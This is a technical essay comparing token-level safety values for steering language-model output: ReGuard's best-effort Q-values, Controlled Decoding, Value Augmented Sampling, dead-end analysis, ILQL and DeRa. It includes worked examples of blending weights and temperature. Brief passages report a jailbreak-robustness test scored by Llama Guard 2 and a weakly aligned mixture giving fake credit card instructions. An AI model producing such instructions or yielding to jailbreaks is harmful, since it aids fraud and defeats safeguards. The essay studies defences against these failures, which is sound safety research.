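The end token has no such ceiling, so always picking the token with the highest value favours stopping as soon as the advice is good enough to raise the margin. After "Steer left", for example, ending the message has a Q-value of 0.6, while adding another word has at most 0.4, even if the longer message would have led to 0.65. The rule still works for the driver who follows only urgent advice. If "Steer left" alone would lead to a crash, the end token has a negative value, and adding "this is urgent" has a higher value.

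The method in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* passes the best next value back through the message unchanged. Doing the same in ReGuard would remove both the ties and the end token's advantage. The present margin would still count, because the value of the previous message's end token already includes it.

### Keeping the text readable

The safety equation has no term for language, so any string of tokens that gets the simulated driver to turn in time is as good as a sentence. Pandya and colleagues warn that training on such an objective with the whole vocabulary available is likely to produce gibberish. Even perfect safety values would be useless for ordinary sampling. If "left" had a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0, softmax at a temperature of 1 would give "left" a probability of about 0.002%, because the other 128,255 tokens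 would share the rest.

Developers who fine-tune language models on human feedback usually prevent gibberish with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the base model's. Pandya and colleagues reject this because ReGuard's Q-values also serve as its monitor, where a negative value means unsafe. A penalty would change the Q-values the model learns, so zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

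An equation from Clavier and colleagues makes the effect concrete. They show that, with a KL penalty on ordinary rewards, the maximum in the Bellman equation becomes

λ · ln Σ P(a′) · exp( Q(s₊, a′) / λ )

where P(a′) is the base model's probability for action a′, the sum is over all actions, and λ is the weight of the penalty. We can put this expression into the barrier example. At 15 metres, turning has a value of 3 and going straight has a value of −2, so the maximum is 3 and the state is safe. Suppose the base model turns only 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the expression gives 0.76. With λ = 10, it gives −1.37, so a monitor would report an unavoidable crash although the driver can still turn. The value now depends on the base model's probabilities as well as on the road.

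The objection applies because ReGuard uses the same numbers to choose tokens and to judge safety. A design with a separate network for choosing tokens could penalise only that network, but it would need another set of adapters.

Pandya and colleagues instead set a hard limit during training, letting the model choose only from the base model's top-p set, with p at 0.9. The maximum in the update must have the same limit, because training never directly corrects the Q-values of tokens outside the set, and some could stay close to their original logits. A leftover value of 5 would exceed every real safety value, and the minimum would then replace it with the present margin, hiding any later failure.

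*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used a top-p limit in reinforcement learning for text. Its method takes its set of allowed tokens from a periodically updated copy of the model in training, so that set can drift during training. ReGuard takes its set from the fixed base model, which prevents this drift.

The limit also changes what zero means, though less than a penalty would. A negative value means that no message made of tokens that are plausible under the base model would prevent the failure. This definition is sensible for advice to a person but could cause problems with multiple-choice answers. If the base model gave "B" a probability of 95%, "B" would be the only allowed answer, and training could not make the guardrail choose "A" or "C". Pandya and colleagues describe the limit as part of ReGuard's training in general, but they list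 p only among the settings for the advice task.

For longer messages, Pandya and colleagues found that the limit wasn't quite enough to keep the text coherent. A token with a probability of 1% can be in the allowed set, and during training the model picks the safest allowed token however unlikely it is. Several unlikely tokens in a row can make a very odd sentence. The researchers therefore blend in the base model's logits when ReGuard generates advice after training.

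### Training cost and the need for a simulator

Each of the three training runs used a single graphics card. The settings differed mainly in the length of the messages and the amount of training:

| | Driving | Shopping | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest message | 1 token | 1 token | 50 tokens |
| Iterations | 400,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Steps in the replay buffer | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
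| Batch size | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Graphics card | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 | RTX A6000 Ada |
| Training time | 66 hours | 150 hours | 80 hours |
| Time per iteration | 0.6 s | 6.8 s | 1.4 s |

Pandya and colleagues also used the same method to train a small network for the driving task. It received the car's exact position and heading as numbers and output steering commands. Training took one hour on the same type of card, while training from text took 66 times as long. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* lists a similar gap as a major limitation of its own method, since training a small agent from scratch takes far less time and compute than fine-tuning a language model. The small network is more efficient when a few numbers describe the whole situation and the only actions are left, right and straight on. However, it can't write advice or work with a shopping page, which three numbers can't describe.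 Each new safety rule also requires another round of training.

The advice task had the hardest conditions for learning. The chance of a random choice fell to 5% only after about 180,000 of its 200,000 iterations. If that chance applies to each token separately, about 64% of 20-token messages still contained at least one random token at that point. For most of the run, the simulated driver would rarely have read a message containing only the model's preferred words.

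The main requirement is a simulator with trustworthy outcomes, because every target contains a measured margin and the model has to cause many failures before it can predict them. At the start of the driving task, 95% of the steering choices are random, which would be unacceptable in a real car. Pandya and colleagues list the need for reliable simulators as a limitation and call it an open challenge in many areas where AI agents act. In their own tasks, a few lines of geometry give the car's position and adding up prices gives the cart total, but the advice task also needs a model of how a person reacts to words. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for this, so the Q-values reflect which phrases work on that model. If real drivers responded differently to an urgent warning, the error would not show up during training.

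## Other token-level values and the future each one assumes

ReGuard's Q-values assume that every later token will be as safe as possible. Most other systems that steer text with values assume that the base model will write the rest without steering, or that a second, better-behaved model will. The value of the same unfinished sentence can be positive under one assumption and negative under another.

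Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Without the discount, the best-effort value in Pandya and colleagues' system is

Q_best(s, a) = max over policies of [ min over later times of ℓ ]

Mudgal and colleagues use a base-policy value in their method, Controlled Decoding:

Q_base(s, a) = average of r when the base model writes the rest

Here r is a reward for the finished text, such as the logarithm of the probability that a classifier considers it safe. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, use the same definition. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, in *Transfer Q⋆*, replace the base model with an aligned model, one that developers have already fine-tuned towards human preferences:

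Q_aligned(s, a) = average of r when the aligned model writes the rest

The formulas differ in the quantity they measure and in the policy they assume will generate the remaining tokens, and these two choices are independent. For example, replacing the maximum in the safety equation with an average weighted by the base model's token probabilities would give a base-policy value for the safety margin.

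### How the assumption affects blended text

Suppose the simulated driver follows only urgent advice, and the assistant can open its message with "Steer left" or "Careful". The driver follows "Steer left" only if the assistant adds "this is urgent", which we can treat as a single token. The base model adds it 5% of the time. The lowest margin ahead is 0.5 with the phrase and −0.5 without it. "Careful" is a complete message, after which the driver picks a manoeuvre at random. The lowest margin ahead is then 0.5 in 40% of cases and −0.5 in the rest.

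"Careful" has a value of −0.1 under both assumptions. "Steer left" has a best-effort value of +0.5, because the assistant could add the phrase, but a base-policy value of −0.45, because the base model usually doesn't. If the base model uses each opening half the time and the temperature is 1, blending gives these failure rates:

| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Blending with best-effort values | 77.7% | 13.7% |
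| Blending with base-policy values | 71.4% | 52.8% |

With a blending weight of 1, steering raises the chance of adding the urgent phrase from 5% to only 12.5%. Best-effort values still make "Steer left" more common, and because 87.5% of those messages fail, the result is slightly worse than no steering. With a weight of 5, the chance rises to 89% and best-effort values work well. Base-policy values favour "Careful" at both weights, which is a mistake at a weight of 5 because the steered assistant would usually have completed "Steer left" safely.

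A positive best-effort value shows that a safe continuation exists, but the blended sampler may not choose it. The value doesn't depend on β or on how likely the base model is to pick the safe token from its top-p set. This makes it suitable for a monitor but a poor forecast of whether the blended text will be safe. The forecast can get worse when safety depends on many choices. If avoiding a failure takes 20 correct choices and the sampler makes each with 95% probability, it makes all of them only 36% of the time, while the best-effort value stays the same. The actual failure rate may be lower, since the sampler recalculates after each token and can sometimes recover from a bad one.

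The value can be too optimistic even in the driving task, where ReGuard doesn't sample at random. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard's predictions with what happened when its own recovery policy took over after a proposed action. ReGuard had classed the action as unsafe in only 56% of the cases where recovery failed, so they conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

Exact base-policy values err in the other direction. Whenever steering moves probability towards tokens with higher base-policy values, it raises the average reward, so the steered text does at least as well on average as the value predicts. Mudgal and colleagues' optimality proof uses an objective that measures the gain from changing one token and letting the base model write the rest, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than optimising whole responses. But their system steers every token, so the value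 becomes less accurate as the steering gets stronger.

One experiment compares the two assumptions on real text. ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), an earlier method, learns the value of a policy that maximises reward regardless of how far it drifts from the base model, then blends that value with the base model's probabilities. Han and colleagues adapted ILQL to learn from newly generated text and found that it did worse than their base-policy value on the same task. The two methods also use different training objectives, so their different assumptions about the future may not explain the whole gap.

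### Dead-end analysis

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao et al., 2023) presents an early safety method for stopping language models from producing toxic text. The method moved from one assumption to the other for practical reasons. It adapted the idea of a dead end, a state from which a bad outcome is inevitable. Because people disagree about what is toxic, the paper defined a dead end as a point from which the text is certain to have at least a given probability of ending badly.

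Their training gives a reward of −1 for a toxic ending and 0 for everything else, with no discount. A token's Q-value is then minus the probability of a toxic ending, and they use it to cap the token's probability:

P(a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a token leads to toxic text 70% of the time, its Q-value is −0.7 and its cap is 30%. A base model probability of 60% would fall to 30%, but a probability of 20% would already be under the cap. Blending lowers the odds of a risky token relative to a safer one, whatever its original probability. To make the method stricter, Cao and colleagues added a threshold ε and used (1 + Q − ε)/(1 − ε) as the cap. With ε at 0.3, this token would have a cap of zero, which removes it.

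Their theory starts from a best-effort value, the lowest chance of a toxic ending that any continuation could achieve. Learning it from a fixed set of texts would require a maximum over tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost none of which appear in the texts at any given point. Untrained Q-values are near zero, which means "no risk", so the maximum would almost always be close to zero. They therefore used SARSA, an update that replaces the maximum with the value of the token that came next in the data. This learns the value of whatever policy wrote the training texts.

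Cao and colleagues prove that the cap still meets their safety condition after this change. The new cap is never looser than the original, because no policy can have a lower chance of a toxic ending than the best one, but it can restrict the text more than necessary. ReGuard keeps the maximum by taking it only over the base model's top-p set and testing its own choices in a simulator.

The researchers tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. An automated scorer, Perspective API, judged the results. The method cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL from 83.2% to 18.5% and outperformed eight other detoxification methods. The scoring model can steer any model that has the same vocabulary, including much larger ones. GPT-3's interface exposed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so the researchers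 set all other probabilities to zero.

### Learning what the base model will write

Controlled Decoding can learn its value in two ways. In CD-FUDGE, which follows the earlier FUDGE method, the base model writes a complete answer, a reward model scores it, and that score becomes the training target at every point in the answer. If the answer scores 0.8, the target is 0.8 after the first token and after the fiftieth. One answer gives a noisy estimate, but over many answers the network learns the average. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal objective, which is the error against the exact base-policy values.

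CD-Q uses a Bellman update instead. For unfinished text, the target is

V(s) = Σ P(a) · V(s + a)

where P(a) is the base model's probability for token a, and V(s + a) is the network's value for the text with that token added. If one token has a probability of 70% and a value of 0.9, and the only other token has a value of 0.2, the target is 0.69. ReGuard's equation would take the maximum over the two tokens. At the end of the text, the target is the reward itself. CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model didn't write, as long as someone has scored them, but it needs the base model's token probabilities throughout training.

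The researchers tested both versions on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. In the tokenwise version, they added the value to the base model's logits for every token. In the blockwise version, the base model wrote several short continuations, the system kept the one with the highest value, and the process repeated from there. They compared both with best-of-K, which generates K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

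When the goal was longer answers, tokenwise steering increased length more than fine-tuning methods such as DPO and IPO did at the same KL divergence. Blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates matched best-of-K with 50 candidates. When the goal was helpful and harmless answers, tokenwise steering offered little improvement over the fine-tuning methods. Blockwise steering improved the answers substantially but didn't match best-of-K.

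The quality of the value function probably explains part of the difference. Length is easy to measure, whereas the reward for helpfulness and harmlessness came from a model trained on human preferences. That reward model picked the preferred answer in 71% of test pairs, but both value functions did so in only about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data and warn that applying alignment techniques to safety requires extreme care.

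The value functions also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, where CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-K. These values assumed that PaLM 2-XXS would write the rest of the text, but a larger model was writing it. A value can evidently be useful even if it doesn't describe the rest of the text exactly.

Han and colleagues use TD(λ) to train a separate value network for Value Augmented Sampling. Each training target mixes the final reward with the network's own estimates at later tokens. In most of their experiments λ was 0.95, which gives an average lookahead of about 20 tokens, compared with only one in ReGuard's update. Steering worked better when the value estimates were more accurate. In a summarisation test, increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples reduced the prediction error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the average reward of the steered summaries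 from 0.287 to 0.411.

GPT-4 preferred this method's summaries to those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, in 60.1% of comparisons. It preferred them to the best of 128 complete summaries in 49.1% of comparisons, close to a tie. The method also works when a company doesn't release a model's weights. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 completed 62.8% of tasks with a home-search tool, and adding a one-billion-parameter value network raised this to 84.5%. The network adjusted only the five most likely tokens at each step.

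Base-policy values are averages, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values. A developer who wants helpful, short answers can therefore train one value for helpfulness and another for brevity, then add them with weights. Han et al. and Mudgal et al. both combine values this way. Best-effort values are harder to combine because each may depend on a different action. If turning left avoids only a barrier and turning right avoids only a cyclist, each hazard alone has a positive best-effort value, even though neither turn is safe. A guardrail for both hazards would have to learn its values from a margin that includes both.

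### Assuming a better future

Chakraborty and colleagues criticise Controlled Decoding for using the base model's continuations as a stand-in for the best ones. They instead use continuations from an aligned model, an existing model fine-tuned for the same reward. At each step, the aligned model proposes ten tokens and writes a complete answer from each. A reward model scores the answers, and the system adds each score to its token's log-probability and outputs the token with the highest total. If the aligned model was tuned for a different reward, a variant reweights each answer by how much more or less likely it would be under a model tuned for the right reward.

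On three sets of prompts, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as highly as those from Controlled Decoding in 65% to 67% of comparisons. The result is weak evidence about the original Controlled Decoding, because the researchers had no code for it and used an approximation without its trained value module. Some of the gain may also come from letting the aligned model propose the tokens. Applying this approach to a safety margin would require a model that already acts safely in the task, and few developers would have one for something like the driving simulator.

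Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, try to correct the base-policy value by including steered answers in the training data. Their method, iterative value refinement, first samples four answers per prompt from the base model and trains a value network to predict their rewards from unfinished text. It then uses the network to steer the base model, collects new answers and trains the network again. The new value assumes that a steered sampler will write the rest of the answer.

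In the driver example with β = 5, this would change the value of "Steer left" from −0.45 to +0.39, because the steered assistant adds the urgent phrase 89% of the time. Blending with the new values would reduce the failure rate from 52.8% to 15.3%. The correction depends on the blending weight β, and at β = 1 the new value would be −0.37, still below the −0.1 for "Careful". Each round also changes the sampler again, so the learned value always applies to the previous sampler.

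In practice, repeating the training helped more in dialogue than in summarisation. In dialogue, it raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third round added only 0.05. In summarisation, it raised the reward from 4.25 to 4.3. GPT-4 preferred the steered dialogue answers to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons, against 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling. However, Liu and colleagues estimate that their method needs eight times as much computation per training batch.

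They also tested it against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained one value function on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on answers from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, then tried both on both models. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers to 200 test prompts:

| Share of answers judged safe | Instruct model | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
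| No steering | 92.87% | 65.27% |
| Value learned from the instruct model | 96.14% | 81.04% |
| Value learned from the uncensored model | 97.48% | 86.17% |

The value function learned from the uncensored model worked better even on the instruct model, though it was trained to predict the outcomes of the uncensored model's continuations. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the uncensored model's answers were more varied. That model also gave unsafe answers about five times as often, so its value function had many more failures to learn from. The training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how well the value functions would work against a new kind of attack. Refusals and useful safe answers also count equally toward a safety rate.

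### Scoring all tokens at once or one at a time

ReGuard scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so generating a token takes one pass through the base model and one through the guardrail. Han and colleagues' network gives one value for a piece of text, so to compare possible next tokens, it has to score the text once with each token added. For the full Llama 3 vocabulary, that would take 128,256 evaluations per generated token.

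They therefore score only the base model's k most likely tokens and give all the others the average of those values. If the base model needs m units of computation per token and the value network needs n, steered generation needs m + kn per token. With k at 20 and two models of the same size, that is 21 times as much computation as the base model alone. With a value network of one billion parameters and a base model of seven billion, it would be about 4 times as much. In their dialogue test, answers steered by a value network of that size still won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered model's answers. They estimate that their method needs at most a sixth of the computation of generating 128 complete answers.

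Chakraborty and colleagues' approach doesn't require training a value function, but it takes far more computation at generation time. A 100-token answer requires about 1,000 trial completions, ten for each token. If each completion stops when the whole answer reaches 100 tokens, the aligned model generates roughly 50,000 tokens to produce the 100 the user sees.

The one-pass design takes much less compute, but Han and colleagues found it harder to train. They gave a Llama 2 model a new output layer with 32,000 Q-values, one per token. Tokens that rarely appeared in the training texts got largely arbitrary values. Averaging over all next tokens in the Bellman update is more exact in theory, but it worked much worse than using only the token that came next in the data, because the average included the bad estimates for rare tokens.

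Restricting generation to the base model's most likely tokens helped considerably, and a limit of a handful of tokens worked about as well as a limit of 2,000. A dueling network, which adds a separate adjustment for each token to a shared value for the text so far, also helped. The adjustments start at zero, so a token whose adjustment has had little training gets roughly the shared value. Even the best version, which trained the two parts separately, didn't match the network that scored one candidate at a time.

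ReGuard's top-p limit protects its training from the same problem. Pandya and colleagues' blending formula has no such limit. It adds a Q-value to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, even when training never directly corrected that Q-value.

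## Adding safety values to the base model's logits

When ReGuard writes advice for the driver, it samples each token from a blend of two sets of scores. For the text so far, s, and a possible next token, a, Pandya and colleagues use the rule

P(a) ∝ exp{ (1/T) · ( Q_base(s, a) + β · Q_safety(s, a) ) }

Q_base is the base model's logit, Q_safety is the safety Q-value, β is the blending weight and T is the temperature. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every token and divide each result by their sum to get probabilities.

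When β is 0, this is ordinary sampling from the base model. When β is very large, the token with the highest safety value is chosen even if it doesn't fit the sentence, and the base logits only break ties. As T approaches 0, the token with the highest combined score gets all the probability.

Only the advice task uses blending, because the top-p limit alone didn't keep its longer messages coherent. The researchers set β to 38 and T to 1.

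Suppose the assistant is choosing the first word of a message to the driver who follows only urgent advice. It has three candidates, with invented scores:

| | "Please" | "Steer" | "Urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| Base model's probability | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Safety Q-value | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Q-value × 38 | −1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Combined score | 23.1 | 24 | 23.9 |
| Probability after blending (T = 1) | 18% | 43% | 39% |

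Blending makes "Urgent" about 11 times as likely and cuts "Please" to a quarter of its former probability. "Steer" also becomes more likely, although its score hasn't changed, because "Please" loses more probability than "Urgent" gains. At any β above 40, "Urgent" would have the highest combined score.

### Trading safety against drift from the base model

At T = 1, the blending rule is the exact solution to an optimisation problem. We want the average safety value of the next token to be high, but we subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. With P for the base model's distribution and π for the new one, we maximise

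Σ π(a) · Q(a) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ P)

The KL divergence is Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / P(a) ), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Multiplying the whole expression by β doesn't change which π is best, and it lets us collect everything into one sum:

Σ π(a) · [ ln P(a) + β · Q(a) − ln π(a) ]

Now define π* as P(a) · exp(β · Q(a)) / Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives ln P(a) + β · Q(a) = ln π*(a) + ln Z. If we substitute this into the sum, it becomes

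ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*, where the divergence is zero. The base model's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so π* is the blending rule at T = 1.

Mudgal and colleagues prove this result for base-policy values and show that the solution is unique. Han and colleagues set a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it and get the same formula, with a β that depends on the limit.

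We can check the trade-off for the three words, with β at 38:

| | Average safety value | KL divergence | Value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.034 | 0 | −0.034 |
| Blended | 0.011 | 0.92 | −0.013 |
| Always "Urgent" | 0.050 | 3.35 | −0.038 |

Always choosing the safest word scores worst, even below the base model. The base model gives that word only a 4% chance, so the penalty outweighs the gain in safety.

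The derivation treats the Q-values as fixed numbers, so it also applies to ReGuard's best-effort values. But it optimises one token at a time. To find the best trade-off for a whole message, the Q-values would have to include the penalties at all later tokens, as in the KL-adjusted maximum from Clavier and colleagues. ReGuard avoids those values so that its monitor keeps working. Using one set of Q-values for both monitoring and blending therefore gives up the best trade-off over the whole message.

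### Temperature also changes the steering

The temperature divides both scores, so we can split the rule into two factors:

exp( Q_base / T ) · exp( (β/T) · Q_safety )

The first factor is the base model sampled at temperature T. The second multiplies it by a safety term whose weight is β/T. At any temperature, the rule still maximises the average safety value minus a KL penalty, but the reference is now the base model at temperature T and the penalty's weight is T/β. In the example, the three probabilities in each cell are for "Please", "Steer" and "Urgent":

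| Temperature | Base model alone | Weight β/T | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88%, 12%, 0.2% | 76 | 8%, 50%, 41% |
| 1 | 71%, 26%, 4% | 38 | 18%, 43%, 39% |
| 2 | 55%, 33%, 12% | 19 | 25%, 39%, 37% |

Developers often lower the temperature to make a model more predictable. Here, that also strengthens the safety term, but it doesn't always make the safest word more likely. The chance of "Urgent" rises from 37% at T = 2 to 41% at T = 0.5, then drops to 27% at T = 0.1 and approaches zero as T falls further, because "Steer" has a slightly higher combined score.

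A developer who wants to change the temperature without changing the safety weight can divide only the base logits by T. At T = 0.5, this would give 50%, 45% and 5%, much closer to the base model than the 8%, 50% and 41% in the table. A blending weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature and where it enters the formula. The two versions are identical at T = 1, which ReGuard uses.

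### Gaps between tokens, not the size of the scores

Pandya and colleagues explain β as a way to match the scales of the two models. Llama's logits are about 20 to 30 and the safety Q-values are about 0.5 to 1, so matching them would take a weight between 20 and 60, a range that includes their choice of 38.

Softmax, however, depends only on the differences between tokens' logits. If we replaced the logits 25, 24 and 22 with the corresponding log-probabilities, −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, the blended probabilities would be the same for every β. But matching average magnitudes would then give a weight of 2 or 3, for the same base model and the same Q-values. The size of Llama's logits, around 25, is therefore no reason to choose 38.

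What matters is how far apart the Q-values of plausible tokens are. In the driving simulator, each gap corresponds to a predicted distance. With β at 38 and T at 1, the effect on the odds between two tokens is:

| Gap in Q-value | Distance | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 cm | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 m | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 2 m | 45 |
| 0.25 | 5 m | 13,000 |

The base model's logit for "Please" is 3 higher than its logit for "Urgent", which makes "Please" about 20 times as likely. An advantage for "Urgent" of about 1.6 metres in predicted clearance cancels this difference. If the advantage is 5 metres, which the car covers in a single step, the difference in the base model's logits hardly matters. The effect of a weight of 38 can therefore be small or overwhelming, depending on the gaps between tokens, which the average magnitudes don't show.

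The weight β also depends on the margin's units. If the simulator measured the margin in metres, every Q-value would be 20 times as large, and a β of 1.9 instead of 38 would produce the same text. The value 38 therefore can't be reused for a margin measured in dollars.

Large weights amplify mistakes in the Q-values too. If the Q-values were exact, words tied at the present margin would get equal safety terms and the base model would choose between them, which is good for fluency. But if the network's estimates for two equally safe words differ by 0.05, blending shifts the odds between them by a factor of 6.7 for no benefit.

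A large weight also magnifies the end token's advantage. After "Steer left" in the earlier example, the gap of 0.2 between ending the message and continuing it multiplies the odds of stopping by about 2,000. If the base model would stop there 1% of the time, the blended model would stop about 95% of the time. This would remove polite padding but could also remove useful explanation.

A more direct way to set β is to try several values and measure the results. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) did this for ILQL in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They tried weights of 4, 8, 16 and infinity (following the Q-values alone) for dialogue and a word-guessing game, and six weights between 1 and 32 for Reddit comments. They reported the best result for each task. These weights aren't comparable with ReGuard's 38 either, because ILQL's rewards have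 their own scale. In the dialogue task, for example, the agent loses one point for each turn in which it doesn't yet have enough information to identify a picture.

### Unreliable values for unlikely tokens

ILQL's decoding rule looks slightly different from ReGuard's:

P(a) ∝ P_base(a) · exp( β · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) )

V(s) is the value of the text so far, and the advantage, Q − V, measures how much better a token is than that value. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes ILQL's rule as rescaling the pre-trained model by a weighted advantage. Since V(s) is the same for every possible next token, it cancels when the scores become probabilities. With the same Q-values and the same β, ILQL's rule and ReGuard's rule at T = 1 therefore give each token the same probability.

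Snell and colleagues also compared blending with training a new policy from the same Q-values. Their agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses points for questions that get a yes-or-no answer. Blending scored −5.57, against −5.96 for a standard method of training a separate policy, where a score closer to zero is better. The methods differed more in how much their scores varied across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for blending and 2.82 for the trained policy. Blending also lets a developer change β without retraining.

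Snell and colleagues found, however, that the Q-function's values can be badly wrong for tokens that would make no sense in the text, because its training data contains almost no examples of them. Exponentiating a wrong value can make an absurd token likely. They suggest removing unlikely tokens with a top-p limit, lowering their probability through the temperature, or pushing their Q-values down during training.

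They preferred the training fix because it needed less tuning at generation time. It adds a small loss term that, as in ordinary language-model training, raises the score of the token in the training text relative to all others. For ReGuard, this term would cause the same problem as a KL penalty. A limit at generation time doesn't change the Q-values.

It is unclear whether ReGuard uses such a limit when it generates advice. The blending formula doesn't include one, but Pandya and colleagues list p = 0.9 alongside β and T among the advice task's settings for training and inference, so they may have applied it in both.

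Suppose they did not, and a nonsensical token had a base logit of 5, which is 20 below "Please". The base model would pick it about 1.5 times in a billion. Safety Q-values of 0.5 and 1 aren't extreme for ReGuard. If the token's Q-value were 0.5, blending would add 19 and bring its score to 24, level with "Steer". If it were 1, the score would be 43, and the token would take almost all the probability.

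Q-values outside the top-p set could be even higher, since they started out as Llama's logits. The adapters change weights that affect all tokens, so these values probably fall during training too. But nothing ensures that they all fall far enough, and a single token whose value stays too high could spoil the text.

Limiting the candidate tokens at generation time also has a drawback. In the example, "Please" and "Steer" together have a probability of 96%, so a top-p set with p = 0.9 would contain only those two. Blending would then give "Please" 29% and "Steer" 71%, and the safest word could not be chosen. Han and colleagues compromise by giving unscored tokens an average value. If their method scored only "Please" and "Steer", "Urgent" would get a value of −0.025 and keep a probability of about 4%. This is safer than trusting an untrained value, but it doesn't help when the right word is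 outside the set.

### A fixed weight or one that adapts

ReGuard uses the same β for every token. The steering is still stronger where the gaps between Q-values are larger, but it does not depend on whether the situation is dangerous. If we add 0.5 to all three Q-values in the example, they become 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and the blended probabilities stay at 18%, 43% and 39%. "Please" would now leave a clearance of 9 metres, so there would be little reason to steer the assistant away from it.

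An adaptive rule could use the level of the safety values as well as the gaps between them, for instance by choosing the smallest β at which the average safety value of the next token reaches a target. With a target of zero, the original example needs a β of 30, at which "Please" and "Urgent" are equally likely and their values cancel. With the higher Q-values, the average is already positive and β can be zero. The calculation needs no further passes through either model, but it needs an upper limit on β for situations where no token reaches the target. The target should probably be above zero, because best-effort values tend to overestimate how safely the sampler will continue. Pandya and colleagues test a cruder kind of adaptation, in which the guardrail gives advice only when the value of the driver's intended action is low.

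Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, developed a method called DeRa that lets an operator change the weight for each user or task. It combines an ordinary reference model with an aligned model:

P = softmax[ λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits ]

We can rewrite the expression in brackets as the reference model's logits plus λ times a difference, the aligned model's logits minus the reference model's. This difference corresponds to the safety Q-value, and λ corresponds to β. There is no scale problem because both models produce logits, so a λ of 0 gives the reference model and a λ of 1 gives the aligned model. ReGuard's β also has a natural zero, but it has no value equivalent to λ = 1.

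DeRa uses the same math as the derivation above. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty ideally produces the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, and a weaker penalty multiplies the reward by a larger factor. The reference and aligned models can therefore be combined to work out what a different penalty would have produced. If the aligned model was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, setting λ to 2 approximates a model trained with 0.05. The result is exact for probabilities of whole responses, but computing those would require a sum over every possible response, so DeRa mixes the logits one token at a time as an approximation.

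Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts, comparing DeRa at λ values from 0.5 to 10 with models trained separately with the corresponding penalties. A PaLM 2 model judged 1,000 sets of summaries, and DeRa generally did about as well as the retrained models, even with λ above 1. At some of the larger λ values, DeRa also beat the original aligned model, which suggests that the original model's training penalty had been too strong.

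Larger weights eventually damage the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words ran together. Asked to rewrite a list of arguments as natural prose without adding claims, the mixture did so at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. A high λ extends the difference between the two models well beyond anything either learned, and a high β similarly amplifies errors in a safety Q-function.

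DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for generation because it runs two models. Averaging the two models' weights into a single model avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. Averaging wouldn't work for ReGuard because one set of weights produces language scores and the other produces distances.

### Access to logits and a shared vocabulary

Blending needs the base model's logits or log-probabilities at every step, before the model picks a token. Either works, since they differ only by a constant. Blending doesn't need the model's weights, so Han and colleagues could steer GPT-3.5 through its interface. But if an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, blending can't raise the probability of a safe token outside that list, and if it returns only finished text, blending is impossible.

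Pandya and colleagues say that one ReGuard guardrail can protect many language models without access to their weights or training data. Their driving tests support this for several Llama models, but in those tests the guardrail reads the model's proposed answer and replaces the whole answer. Blending instead adjusts token scores, so the claim may not hold for blended text.

The two models must also share a vocabulary, because adding their scores for entry 5,000 makes sense only if that entry is the same piece of text in both. The advice task meets this condition because ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of the base model. A guardrail trained from Llama 3 couldn't directly steer a Qwen model, which splits text into different tokens.

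Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, tackle this problem for refusals. They start from the observation that fine-tuning a model for medicine or finance can weaken its safety training, and they borrow the missing behaviour from a small, safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each blended step, their system:

1. takes the small model's 50 most likely next tokens;
2. converts each one to text and splits that text again with the specialist model's tokeniser;
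3. if the result is a single token, gives it a score of α times the small model's probability plus (1 − α) times the specialist's, with α normally at 0.5;
4. rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

When the two models come from different families, the specialist's tokenizer splits about 12% of the small model's tokens into several pieces. The default version drops these tokens, and another version keeps only the first piece of each.

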